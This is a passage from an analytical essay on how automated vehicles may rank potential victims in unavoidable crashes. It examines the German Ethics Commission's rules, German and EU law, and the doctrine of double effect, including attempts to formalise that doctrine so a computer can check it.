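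The commission acknowledged that lawyers and philosophers dispute this judgment, but it thought lawmakers should observe it. It is less clear how far the judgment applies to cars. An engineer who writes a car's planner doesn't know who will be in front of the car, unlike soldiers who fire at an airliner knowing that the people aboard will die. The soldiers also introduce a new lethal force, while a car that can't stop is already a danger to whoever is in its way. Carmakers are also private companies, although the state approves their cars and would be responsible for any ranking it required them to install.

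### No offsetting, but fewer victims

In section 1.6 of its report, the Ethics Commission tried to combine the judgment with a concern for numbers. It reasoned that programming a car differs from the aircraft case because nobody can yet identify the victims. A car could therefore be programmed to damage property rather than injure people, to injure rather than kill, and to harm fewer people rather than more, provided that the program reduced the risk to every road user equally. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination.

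The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several in an emergency. It classed every killing or serious injury by an automated vehicle as a wrong, and said that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others.

Suppose we swap the people in the opening case, so that two are in the lane and one is standing beside it. A program that minimises the number of victims steers into the person beside the lane. That looks like the offsetting the commission had just forbidden, since someone who was safe dies so that two others can live. Programmers wrote the program before anyone knew who would be there, but the car can only carry it out in an emergency, with particular people in front of it.

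The paragraphs would be consistent if "general programming" meant earlier braking, lower speeds and longer following distances, which reduce the number of victims without sending the car towards anyone. That reading doesn't fit the commission's wording very well, because the commission listed minimising the number of people injured or killed as an aim that programmers might adopt.

A better reading is that a company may install the rule, but each death it causes remains a wrong. The commission's discussion of liability, which compared automated systems to airbags, supports this. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything people could reasonably expect to minimise such risks. So a court could clear the manufacturer without declaring that the victim was rightly sacrificed. The analogy is imperfect because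 an airbag that kills has malfunctioned, whereas a car that steers into one person to miss two has worked as designed.

The commission then considered cases in which several lives are already in immediate danger and the only aim is to save as many innocent people as possible. In these cases, the commission thought it seemed reasonable to require the action that would result in the fewest deaths. But its members did not settle the discussion satisfactorily or agree on every point, and they recommended further study. German lawmakers have faced the same question over triage in hospitals.

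Their difficulty is understandable, because the hijacked passengers and the people below them were also all in immediate danger, and the judges still forbade the state to kill the passengers to save more people. The commission's exception must therefore be narrower than it looks. Perhaps it covers only choices about whom to save, or cases where the vehicle will hit someone in a threatened group whatever it does.

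Even the narrower version is hard to program, because who counts as already threatened depends on what the car would do by default. In the swapped case, the person beside the lane is safe as long as the car stays in it. If an engineer had made the car swerve by default, that person would already be in danger, and the two in the lane would be safe. A rule that protects people who are not yet threatened therefore gives moral weight to a technical default.

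Passengers raise a similar problem. In section 1.7, the commission denied that a car's user has a duty to die for others, so protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people. It then repeated that those involved in the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who are not. Elsewhere in the report, it described a car on a hillside road that detects several children playing ahead and can avoid endangering them only by driving over the cliff. If the children are uninvolved, the car may not sacrifice them to save its user, but the user has no duty to die for them either. The commission did not explain who counts as uninvolved, or which principle takes priority when the two conflict.

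### Should anyone decide such things in advance?

The commission introduced the cliff case, in section 1.3, to argue that automation could take moral decisions away from people. The driver of an ordinary car would decide for himself whether to risk his own death, but in an automated car a programmer or a learning machine would already have made that decision. The programmer might even choose what most people think is right, but the driver still would not have made the choice. The commission argued that, taken to its conclusion, this would leave people governed by others ("heteronomous") in matters of life and death. It also feared a paternalistic state that prescribes the correct course of action.

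Rule 8 contains a legal version of this objection. Under German law, a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others has acted unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court decides culpability afterwards, in light of the special circumstances. The commission argued that such judgments can't easily be turned into a general rule written beforehand. This seems right about excuses, which apply to someone who acted under terrible pressure and leave the act itself unlawful. If a legislature turned the excuse into a programming instruction, it would be permitting the act, and the permission would go to a company that was under no such pressure.

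This doesn't mean that drivers decide better than designers. Rule 8 refers to a responsible driver who can make correct moral judgements, but someone with a second to react is hardly judging. Designers have time to examine crash records, run simulations and listen to the people who would bear the risk. Others can also find mistakes in the designers' reasoning before anyone is hurt. The commission conceded that intuitive decisions have drawbacks as well as benefits.

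The argument from autonomy also covers fewer cases than the commission suggested. It has some force when the user's own life is at stake. But a pedestrian has no say in whether a car hits her, even when a driver makes the choice instead of a programmer. And an empty car has no driver whose freedom the programming could take away.

A car without a rule for dilemmas still hits somebody when it faces one, so a manufacturer that refuses to write a rule leaves the outcome to weights chosen for other purposes. The commission's worries are good reasons to keep such rules simple and to have outsiders examine them. The independent public agency it proposed to collect the lessons from accidents would help with this.

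### From recommendation to law

The German parliament passed its Act on Autonomous Driving in July 2021. In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) describe it as the first comprehensive national law on the subject, but also as a cautious "proof of concept" that permits driverless vehicles only in designated areas and mostly suits public and corporate transport. Lütge, who criticises gaps in the law, was the professor of business ethics on the commission that wrote the rules behind it.

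The Act's main provision on victims is now part of section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909). It requires a driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system, which must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must take their importance into account and give the highest priority to protecting human life. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must apply "no further weighting" based on personal characteristics.

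The legislature left much of rule 9 out of section 1e, which contains no ban on offsetting victims, no permission for programming that reduces their number, and no protection for uninvolved people. The Act does ban distinguishing between people by personal characteristics, but only where human lives are in danger, while the commission's ban covers every unavoidable accident. A system that used age to decide which of two people should suffer a broken wrist would violate rule 9 but would not clearly violate section 1e.

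The Act does not give the choice back to a human either, so nobody takes the place of the responsible driver in rule 8. It requires a technical supervisor, who can switch off the driving system and approve or specify certain manoeuvres remotely. But the vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger road users or bystanders, the vehicle must not carry it out and must bring itself to a safe stop instead.

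EU law has a similar ban. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical requirements that a driverless vehicle must meet for *type-approval*, the official confirmation that a design is fit for sale. Annex II requires the system to give the protection of human life the highest priority. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, point 2.1.1.1 forbids "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". Point 2.1.1.2 forbids manufacturers to rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside it. Under point 2.1.2, the system's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take account of how vulnerable the road users are.

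Section 1e leaves open whether a planner may put its own passengers strictly first, but under point 2.1.1.2 such a planner could not lawfully get EU approval. This rules out the selfish planner used in the Munich experiments and any strict priority order with passengers at the top. The rule doesn't prevent a manufacturer from putting cyclists ahead of passengers, though, and it is compatible with the small discount that the Munich planner applies to the risk to people in motor vehicles.

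Amendments in 2026 did not change these provisions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* changed some definitions and tests and added an annex on automated valet parking, but it did not alter Annex II. Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in May 2026, has the same three requirements, word for word, as the 2023 version published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz. The newer text also accepts EU type-approval in place of a German operating permit.

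The annex on valet parking shows how rule 5 can work in practice. A self-parking car may not exceed 30 km/h, and it must avoid every collision with a person or obstacle in its path. This is a reasonable demand at such speeds in a car park, and a car that meets it has no victims to rank. Lawmakers can't impose the same duty on a car in fast traffic, where someone may step out within its stopping distance.

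| Issue | Ethics Commission, 2017 | German Act, section 1e | EU regulation, Annex II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal traits | No distinctions in any unavoidable accident | No weighting when lives are in danger | No weighting when lives are in danger |
| Number of victims | No offsetting, but general programming "may be justifiable" | No express rule | No express rule |
| People inside and outside | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved | No express rule | Those outside must not rank below those inside |
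| Vulnerability | As little risk as possible to vulnerable road users | No express rule | The system should take it into account |

### Is jaywalking a personal characteristic?

Kriebitz and colleagues point out that the German Act does not define personal characteristics. They imagine a car that must hit either a jaywalker or someone obeying the law, and doubt that obeying the law is a characteristic comparable to ethnicity, body size, age or gender.

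The commission's examples support that doubt, because age, gender and constitution are lasting traits, while crossing on red is a brief act. If conduct is not a personal characteristic, the ban doesn't cover the Munich planner's responsibility term, which gives less weight to the risk to people who break traffic rules. A manufacturer's lawyer could also cite the aircraft judgment, in which the judges allowed the state to hold attackers responsible for the consequences of their own choices.

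However, that judgment only weakly supports giving jaywalkers less weight. The attackers intended to kill and could stop at any moment, whereas a jaywalker is attacking nobody and can't take back the decision to cross once the car is too close. The lower weight would also fall more often on young children and people with dementia if they step into the road against the lights more often than others do, and a court might then decide that the car is weighting people by age or disability. The Act's wording would allow a court to decide either way.

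### May a car count people?

By the ordinary meaning of the words, a system may consider how many people it would harm, because the size of a group isn't a characteristic of anyone in it. The German Act also requires a system that reduces harm. A defender of a number-based rule could rely on both points. The question matters for ordinary planners as well as for special rules about dilemmas, because the Munich planner adds up everyone's risk, so each additional person in a trajectory's path worsens its score.

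The constitutional background, however, weighs against counting lives. Kriebitz and colleagues find it plausible that the Act follows a Kantian line, given that both the commission and the Constitutional Court opposed offsetting lives. A German statute can't override the Basic Law, so this would matter even if the Act's wording favoured counting. But the constitutional argument is suggestive at best, because the judgment concerned a state that kills people deliberately, and the commission itself thought that programming was different when the victims weren't known.

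A manufacturer could still defend two designs. A car that steers towards the smaller group reduces harm without using anyone's characteristics, and one that only brakes in its lane doesn't offset one person against another. Kriebitz and colleagues want a clear statement from the public sector, because they think companies lack the moral legitimacy to settle such questions where ethics gives no clear answer. They don't consider the matter urgent while the law covers only a few vehicles in limited areas, but they expect it to become urgent as private use expands.

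### Heeding vulnerability without weighing people

The EU regulation requires manufacturers to ignore personal characteristics when lives are at risk, but advises them to consider vulnerability. Personal characteristics and vulnerability overlap, because frailty is both a physical characteristic and a kind of vulnerability.

One solution is to read "vulnerability" as referring to how people travel. Elsewhere in Annex II, the European Commission gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users. A planner can recognise that someone has no vehicle around them without estimating their age or health, and the Munich planner does so. The rule then protects a strong young cyclist as much as a frail one.

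A planner that assumed the same weight for every pedestrian could still estimate their change of speed in a crash fairly accurately. In the Munich formula, a lighter person undergoes a larger change of speed, but the difference is small. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary pedestrian at 36 km/h, an 80 kg adult changes speed by about 34.2 km/h and a 25 kg child by about 35.4 km/h. The formula also ignores fragile bones, which is a bigger problem.

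This reading is hard to apply to wheelchair users. The European Commission lists them among the road users that a vehicle must detect and respond to, and they often can't jump out of the way. But their means of travel is tied to their disability, so a planner that gives them extra protection because they are vulnerable is also using a personal characteristic, although to their advantage. The ban has no exception for favourable treatment. It is also an obligation ("shall not"), while the point on vulnerability is only a recommendation ("should"), so the ban presumably takes precedence if the two conflict when lives are at stake.

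The ban usually needn't conflict with extra care for vulnerable people. A car can slow down near a wheelchair user, a school or a nursing home, losing a few seconds without making anyone else less safe. The ban applies only "in the event of an unavoidable alternative risk to human life", so it doesn't affect this kind of caution.

It is much less clear when such an event begins. On a narrow reading, the event is only the last second before a certain crash. On a wide reading, it also includes a car overtaking a child on a bicycle while traffic approaches in the other lane. The car distributes a small risk of death, which it can't reduce to zero, between the child and the people in the oncoming cars, and the ban would stop it from leaving a larger gap because the cyclist is a child. If dilemmas are only the extreme case of managing risk, as the European Commission's expert group held in 2020,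 no sharp boundary separates the two situations. The narrow reading lets cars take sensible care around children, but it also means the ban covers almost none of the risk that planners distribute.

### How would anyone check?

German law makes the manufacturer declare that the vehicle meets the requirements of section 1e. The vehicle's keeper must store data from conflicts, accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves, including the vehicle's position, speed, acceleration and software status. When an emergency manoeuvre begins, the EU regulation requires a record of the time, the place, the software version and, where appropriate, the reason. Neither list includes the rejected trajectories or their scores, which are also missing from Waymo's public files.

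Officials can learn more before a vehicle goes on sale. The documents for EU approval must outline the software's architecture and explain how the manufacturer determined the system's logic. If the logic contains a line that multiplies a person's risk by a factor for age, an inspector can find it, so the ban works well against this kind of explicit ranking.

The ban on weighting people by personal traits works much less well for implicit rankings. Suppose a car's planner learned from recorded traffic, and its sensors recognise children later than adults. The car would hit more children, although no part of it weights anybody by age. The manufacturer could truthfully say that the system does not "provide for" any such weighting. A regulator would have to test how the car treats different groups, and would still need another ground for refusing approval, such as the general duty to minimise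 risks to road users. The rules therefore forbid engineers to write a ranking by personal traits, but they don't ensure that cars will treat people equally.

### The United Nations rules and other countries

Car safety rules are partly international. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations, which are close to taking effect, set common safety requirements and a shared method of validating vehicles.

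There are two instruments because countries belong to different treaties. One is a draft UN regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose members include Germany and the United Kingdom. The United Nations (2026) notified the members about the draft on 30 July 2026, and the draft will become a regulation unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027.

The United States and China do not belong to the 1958 agreement, but they have joined a parallel one from 1998, which lets each country decide whether to write a global technical regulation into its own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the proposed regulation and lists a safety management system, a documented case that the vehicle can drive safely, monitoring after it goes on sale, and validation by simulation, track tests and road tests. These are duties to demonstrate and monitor safety. A ban on weighting people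 by their characteristics is a different kind of rule because it restricts how a manufacturer may achieve safety as well as how much safety the vehicle must deliver.

The international rules could change who approves driverless cars for use in Germany without changing what their planners may do. Section 1e now also accepts comparable approvals under other rules that apply in Germany, which could come to include the new UN regulation. But the Act makes compliance with its technical requirements a separate condition from approval, so a car approved under those other rules still may not weight people by their personal characteristics when it endangers their lives.

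## Does it matter whether the harm is intended?

The German and EU rules restrict which facts about people a planner may weigh, but they don't distinguish between hitting someone while avoiding others and hitting someone in order to save others. The much older doctrine of *double effect* treats that difference as decisive. It holds that causing a harm can be permissible if the harm is only a foreseen side effect, even when it would be wrong to intend the same harm as an end or a means.

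### From Aquinas to the four conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who used it in the thirteenth century to defend killing in self-defence. Augustine had condemned such killing as a product of excessive self-love. Aquinas answered that one act can have two effects, here saving your life and killing your attacker, and that you may act if you intend only to save your life. He added that using more force than necessary is unlawful.

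Later Catholic writers set out four conditions, and Joseph Mangan's wording from 1949 is typical. The act must be good in itself, or at least morally neutral. The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The bad effect must not produce the good one. The agent must also have a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect. In traditional Catholic teaching, the ban on intentionally killing the innocent has no exceptions. A secular version can treat intended harm as merely harder to justify.

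Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine of double effect with two bomber pilots. In the version in McMahan's *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009), both are fighting a just war and bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber picks the facility only because the explosion will demolish the hospital and frighten the enemy into surrender. Both raids kill the children, but the doctrine condemns the terror bomber's raid and may permit the tactical bomber's if destroying the facility is important enough.

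Foot took the doctrine seriously before she rejected it. She pointed out that it doesn't excuse everything people merely foresee, since merchants who knowingly sell poisonous cooking oil are murderers even if no death is part of their plan. She also saw a practical difference between her tram driver and her judge. If the man on the track finds a foothold in the tunnel wall and survives, the driver doesn't get down and kill him with a crowbar. The judge needs his prisoner dead, so if the hanging fails, he must kill him some other way. Foot thought this difference mattered a great deal in an uncertain world, but only because it affects how likely the death is, and it didn't persuade her that intending a death is worse in itself.

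### The closeness problem

The doctrine needs a line between what people intend and the side effects of their actions, but someone defending an act can draw that line almost anywhere. In Foot's example, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of potholers behind him as floodwater rises. If they used their stick of dynamite to clear the way, they could claim that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Jonathan Bennett found a similar excuse for the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to look dead until the enemy surrenders. His plan would still work if they all survived in deep shelters without the enemy knowing. McMahan (1994) argues in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that hardly anyone who kills intends a death in this narrow sense, so the doctrine would forbid very little.

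Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to solve this by distinguishing direct from indirect agency. In *direct agency*, an agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves a purpose, and they come to harm through it. The terror bomber's act is an example because he wants his bombs to strike the civilians, whatever he hopes will happen to them afterwards. Quinn thought direct agency needed a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency because it presumes that the victim is "available for one's purposes".

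This distinction covers too many acts. A court that summons a juror, for example, deliberately involves her in its plans and restricts her liberty. Quinn therefore applied his rule only to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the intention, which excludes the summons. But McMahan imagined someone who asks a wealthy uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows, hoping for the one-in-a-million chance that lightning will kill him so that they inherit his money. The request violates no right, so Quinn's rule treats it just like an innocent one. McMahan still thought Quinn's version was the most promising available and proposed a way to repair it.

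### The loop and the doctrine of triple effect

In her 1985 paper, Thomson considered a test for whether an agent uses one person to save five. The agent uses that person only if she could not have saved the five had he vanished just before she acted. The surgeon who needs a visitor's organs meets this condition, but the bystander who turns the trolley onto a side track does not.

Thomson then imagined that the side track looped back to the five, so that the trolley would kill them from the other direction if the one man's body didn't stop it. The bystander now needs the man to be there, just as the surgeon needs his visitor. Yet Thomson couldn't believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference. She concluded that the idea of using people couldn't explain why the surgeon must not operate.

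Fewer people share her judgement about the loop than philosophers tend to assume. Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, cites Marc Hauser's online Moral Sense Test. About 90% of respondents thought it permissible to divert the trolley onto an ordinary side track, and about 90% thought it impermissible to shove a man off a bridge to stop it. Respondents split roughly 50–50 on a loop like Thomson's. The case is therefore weaker evidence against double effect than its fame suggests, because the half who objected may have been reacting to the feature the doctrine picks out.

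Kamm accepts Thomson's judgement about the loop and tries to save the distinction with a *doctrine of triple effect*, which separates acting *in order to* produce an effect from acting *because* the effect will occur. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao 2008) explains this with Kamm's example of a party. You give the party to have fun. You wouldn't give it if you had to clean up alone, but you expect your friends to feel indebted and help. You act because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way. Kamm thinks the loop works similarly. The bystander turns the trolley to keep it from hitting the five from the front, but it would then come at them from behind. She turns it anyway because the man's body will stop it.

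If Kamm is right, a common test for intention fails. Under that test, you intend an effect if you would not have acted without it, so the host would intend the indebtedness. Kamm prefers three marks of intention that she takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. People who intend a result look for ways to achieve it, try another way if the first fails, and drop plans that conflict with it. The bystander needn't do any of this. If the trolley were about to jump over the man, she needn't give it an extra push to make sure it hit him, and she could try to pull him clear without contradicting her own intentions.

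Liao has two good replies. The first is that nobody at the switch wants to save the five only from a trolley coming from the front, because one coming from behind would also kill them. The second is that the criteria for intention are too strict. Suppose your mortal enemy asks you to pass a tray of nuts, not knowing that it contains some he is fatally allergic to. You know this and pass him the tray. You didn't search for a way to kill him and you won't try again if he declines, but you plainly intend his death. Liao also doubts that the distinction matters morally, since a host who counts on his friends' sense of obligation is already taking advantage of them. Otsuka notes that Kamm herself doesn't endorse triple effect without qualification.

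### Should the pilot look inward?

Thomson's broader objection, which T. M. Scanlon shares, is that an agent's intentions generally don't bear on whether an act is permissible. Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb the facility beside the hospital. She thinks it would be odd to tell him that it depends on what he would intend, as though he had to look inside himself to find out. The reasons for and against the raid are facts about the world, such as who will die and what their deaths will achieve. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon makes the same point about a prime minister whose commander proposes a raid.

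Scanlon still has to explain why double effect seems so plausible. He compares two decisions. In one, as in Foot's scarce drug case, doctors give the drug to five patients instead of one. In the other, they withhold it from the one patient so that he dies and they can transplant his organs into five others. Most people accept the first decision and reject the second, although the doctors withhold the drug from him in both. Scanlon thinks the need for the drug elsewhere justifies an exception to the duty to treat him, while the need for his organs does not. Because the doctors who act on this bad reason also have a bad intention, it is easy to mistake the intention for what makes the decision wrong. He also distinguishes using a moral principle to decide what to do from using it to judge afterwards how someone decided. He thinks intentions matter mainly to the later judgement, though he leaves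 open whether they sometimes affect permissibility too.

McMahan replies that defenders of double effect never told anyone to inspect their own intentions. A pilot who wants to act permissibly usually forms his intention after working out what he may do. But a pilot who already intends to kill the children can ask whether he may drop the bombs for that reason, and "no" is a sensible answer.

McMahan also offers a counterexample to the critics' standard. Kamm argues that the terror bomber's victims can't object to his intention, because it changes nothing that happens to them. In McMahan's case, an enemy is about to murder a man, and you could save him only by breaking several of your own bones, so you may let him die. Instead, you shoot him in the head first, to keep his organs fit for transplant. He would have died at the same moment anyway, so by Kamm's standard he has no complaint. Yet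 it seems that you wrong him by killing him. If it matters who kills him, even though he dies either way, the agent's intention might matter too.

McMahan thinks critics have probably made double effect a minority view among moral philosophers. Some critics dispute even the intuitions behind it. According to Moschella, Steinhoff sees no difference in permissibility between two cases that differ only in the agent's intention.

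Writing a harm-ranking policy differs from advising a pilot in the middle of a raid, because the programmer can decide calmly in advance. The philosopher Holton connects double effect with resolutions that people form in advance so that a war or a terrorist attack doesn't tempt them into policies they would have rejected when calm. The programmer's rule also needn't mention anyone's state of mind. "Never take a path whose benefit depends on hitting somebody" describes how the path works, which a program can check from the facts of the situation.

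### A version that a computer can check

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote the doctrine in a formal logic so that a program could prove whether an action complies with it. Their conditions are:

- C1: The action is not forbidden.
- C2: Its net benefit exceeds some positive amount, γ.
- C3: The agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones.
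- C4: The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
- C5: If there are bad effects, the agent would rather be in a different situation and not have to act. In other words, the action is unavoidable.

C2 relies on a *utility function*, which gives a number to every state of affairs *f* at every time *t*. The one in their simulations is very simple:

$$\mu(f,t) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } f \text{ is a person's death} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

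C4 needs a definition of "means". Let Γ stand for everything in the system's model of the situation, and let Γ₋ₑ stand for what remains after deleting every statement that mentions the people or things involved in a harm *e*. If *e* comes before a good result *g*, then in simplified notation:

$$e \text{ is a means to } g \iff \Gamma \vdash g \ \text{ and } \ \Gamma_{-e} \vdash \neg g$$

The symbol ⊢ means that the program can prove what follows it. Under this test, the harm is a means to the good result if that result no longer occurs when the harmed person is removed from the model. Thomson had stated almost the same test 32 years earlier and found it too simple.

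Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran the program on two trolley cases. In both, a trolley is about to kill two people. In the first, the agent can divert it onto a track where it will kill a third person. In the second, the agent can push the third person in front of it. Either action would leave one person dead instead of two, a gain of one unit, which exceeds the threshold (γ) of 0.5 they had set. The program approved diverting the trolley but rejected the push. Each model had fewer than 40 statements, and each simulation took about a second.

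The program rejected the push because the push failed C4, the only condition that separated the two cases. C4 depends on causes and effects, not on anybody's mind. C1 and C3 held in both cases, so under the model, an agent who shoves someone under a trolley doesn't intend his death. This is because the model includes a duty to save the two people, and an agent that has this duty, knows the situation and believes it has the duty will intend to save them. Thomson would dispute the program's verdict on the loop, but she couldn't complain that C4 makes the agent examine its own intentions.

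The same detail is also a problem for triple effect, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say their version includes. In the loop case, the two people die if the third person is missing from the model, so C4 forbids turning the trolley. A programmer who wanted to permit the turn, as Kamm does, could drop C4 and rely on C3, but the program would then also permit the push. It would need a much richer account of intention to treat the two cases differently.

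They left out C5 because it requires a program to reason about what the agent would prefer if things were different, which is computationally hard. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, list the same five conditions and again postpone C5. Without C5, the other conditions can permit needless harm. Suppose a car could avoid five people by steering left onto an empty verge or right into one pedestrian. Steering right saves four lives on balance, doesn't use the pedestrian as a means of saving the five and needn't involve any wish to hurt him, so it satisfies C1 to C4. Only C5 rules it out. Most informal versions of the doctrine avoid this problem because they require agents to look for less harmful alternatives.

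The formal version also couldn't handle uncertainty, although its authors were working on this. A planner that uses collision probabilities couldn't use it as it stands. Few researchers have tried to build such systems. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computing and listed three frameworks that apply double effect, including this one, compared with seven for utilitarianism.

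### Two cars and one victim

Suppose a car's brakes have failed and five people are standing in its lane. The car swerves and kills one person beside the lane. If each death counts as one unit of harm, swerving reduces the harm by four units. If the one person is removed from the model, the five still survive because the car has left their lane. The death is therefore a side effect, and the swerve satisfies C4.

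Now suppose the car can't leave its lane, and one person is standing at the edge of it, in front of the five. The car steers into that person because the body will stop it, again saving a net four lives. Without that person, the car would roll on and kill the five. The death is now a means of saving them, so C4 forbids the manoeuvre. A rule that only counted deaths would treat the two cases alike.

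The second car's plan depends on the person being in the way, but it would work just as well if he survived. Bennett's excuse still fails under the formal test, which removes the person from the scenario rather than just his death, and so counts the harm as a means. In this respect, the formal version is closer to Quinn's version of the doctrine than to the traditional one.

The second case is also physically far-fetched, because hitting a pedestrian barely slows a car. Steering into another vehicle would slow the car more, but injuries to that vehicle's occupants would count as side effects, since an empty vehicle would stop the car too.

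Other cases expose faults in the test. In Keeling's example, a driverless car could save a crowd by ramming a motorcyclist who is skidding towards it. Without the motorcyclist, the crowd would not be in danger, so the test classes his death as a side effect. Yet ramming him is how the car would save the crowd. The test would also class the death of anyone else who poses a threat as a side effect, including the gunman in the 2021 paper by Bringsjord and colleagues, whom the police may shoot to save four officers. Aquinas also thought that killing an attacker could be a side effect, but because of what the defender intends, not because the danger disappears along with the attacker.

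The test fails in the opposite direction when the harmed person is also the one who benefits. A car might be unable to miss a pedestrian but able to turn so that it breaks her leg instead of killing her. Removing her from the model leaves nobody to save, so the broken leg appears to count as a means, and C4 would forbid the turn that would save her life. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition becomes unintuitive when the same object is involved in both effects, and offer it only as a first attempt.

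A better test would be whether the five would still live if the car passed through the one person without any impact. This gives the same answers for the two cars, classes ramming the motorcyclist as a means, and permits the car to break the pedestrian's leg. It would also class shooting the gunman as a means, so anyone who used it would need a separate rule to permit self-defence.

Both tests are more lenient than the standard the German Constitutional Court applied. The court held that shooting down a hijacked airliner kills the passengers as a means of saving others. But shooting down the plane would protect people on the ground just as well if it carried no passengers, so under either test the passengers' deaths are a side effect. The court was applying a broader idea of treating someone as an object. A carmaker that followed double effect could therefore still violate German constitutional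 law.

### Double effect still needs a measure of harm

A car hardly ever gains anything from hitting someone, so C4 will seldom exclude a trajectory. That leaves most of the hard choices to C2, which can't work until somebody has decided how to measure harm.

The threshold γ is one part of that decision. At 0.5, a car may kill one person to save two. At 1, it may not, because the net gain of one life doesn't exceed the threshold. At 3, it may kill one to save five but not to save four. The doctrine doesn't determine the right number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics find the proportionality condition vague and think more specific principles provide the real justification. That complaint seems especially strong for machines, since a program can't apply the phrase "a proportionately grave reason".

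The utility function in the simulations assigns a value of zero to everything except death, so a car using it could paralyse ten people to avoid one death.

An engineer could make the utility function depend on who dies. Suppose it counts a child's death as a loss of two units and a pensioner's as a loss of one. Swerving away from a child and killing a pensioner then gains one unit, which exceeds 0.5. The pensioner's death isn't a means to anything and nobody intends it, so the swerve satisfies C2, C3 and C4. If both deaths counted as a loss of one unit, the gain would be zero and the car would stay in its lane. Double effect therefore doesn't forbid trait-based ranking. A programmer could ban such swerves by listing them as forbidden under C1, but it would be simpler to require the utility function to value everyone's death equally. Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act imposes a similar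 requirement.

Special duties complicate the measure further. The encyclopedia discusses Patrick Lin's case of a driverless car on a cliffside road that meets a school bus in its lane and might go over the cliff, sacrificing its passengers to spare the children. The passengers' deaths would be a side effect, since sending an empty car over the cliff would spare the children just as well. But a bystander at a trolley switch has no special duty to anyone on the tracks, whereas the passengers may be owed something because they trusted the car to carry them. An engineer would still have to decide how much weight to give that duty, even after classifying the harm as a side effect.

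The ban on harmful means does apply to at least one ordinary planning rule. The Munich planner's equality term penalises gaps between people's risks, so a planner could improve its score on that term by making a safe person less safe. The added danger would then be the means of closing the gap, which gives someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect a reason to leave the term out.

### Is choosing by trait a kind of targeting?

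Lin has also argued that *crash-optimisation*, programming a car to prefer hitting one kind of thing to another, amounts to targeting. Like a targeting weapon, such a car detects objects, classifies them and steers towards one of them. If Lin is right, choosing a victim by trait would turn a side effect into an intended harm, and double effect would forbid trait-based ranking after all.

Whether he is right depends on how the trait affects the score. Suppose a planner gives an old person's safety some weight, but less than a child's, and swerves away from the child and hits the old person. It would have scored that path higher if the old person had not been there, so his presence counts against the plan, just as the presence of civilians does for the tactical bomber. A planner that gave him no weight at all would score the path the same whether or not he was there, which is contemptuous but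 still not targeting.

If the planner earns a reward for hitting him, however, it might target him in the full sense, steering towards him when the road is otherwise clear, going straight on when he is absent, and correcting its course if he jumps aside. A trait could also make someone useful to the plan. A light vehicle with failed brakes might aim for the heaviest person in reach because a heavy body would stop it sooner, which would be using the person in just the way Quinn described.

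Lin's charge therefore doesn't fit the rankings that people usually propose, which lower some people's protection without seeking to harm them. It may sound convincing because people are more likely to call an effect intentional if they disapprove of it, as Joshua Knobe's research found. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which discusses this research, gives the example of someone who diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Many people would say that this person intended the workman's death, but wouldn't say so of someone who diverted the trolley to save five lives, even though the death plays the same causal part in both cases. If people call trait-based ranking "targeting" because they already think it is wrong, they can't also use the word as their argument for banning it.

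A better argument for banning trait-based ranking starts from the old person's complaint that the designers made the street more dangerous for him than for others because of his age. Anscombe's objection to the rescuer who prefers the rich out of contempt for the poor has the same form. The old person's complaint doesn't depend on whether anyone intended to harm him, so the ban doesn't need the doctrine of double effect.

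### Whose intention counts?

A crash can involve a programmer who wrote the rule, an operator who sent the vehicle out, and the system that picked the path. The traditional doctrine of double effect assumes that one person does all three.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think the system's own intentions matter. They imagine two driverless cars that must each hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and kills them when it can. Its action fails their test and the other car's passes, though the outcome is the same. They conclude that anyone who wants to verify a system needs access to its intentions at all times. They don't think a utility function can provide that information, because people highly value winning a million dollars without intending to win it. In their view, an intention depends on at least the value of an outcome and the perceived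 chance of achieving it.

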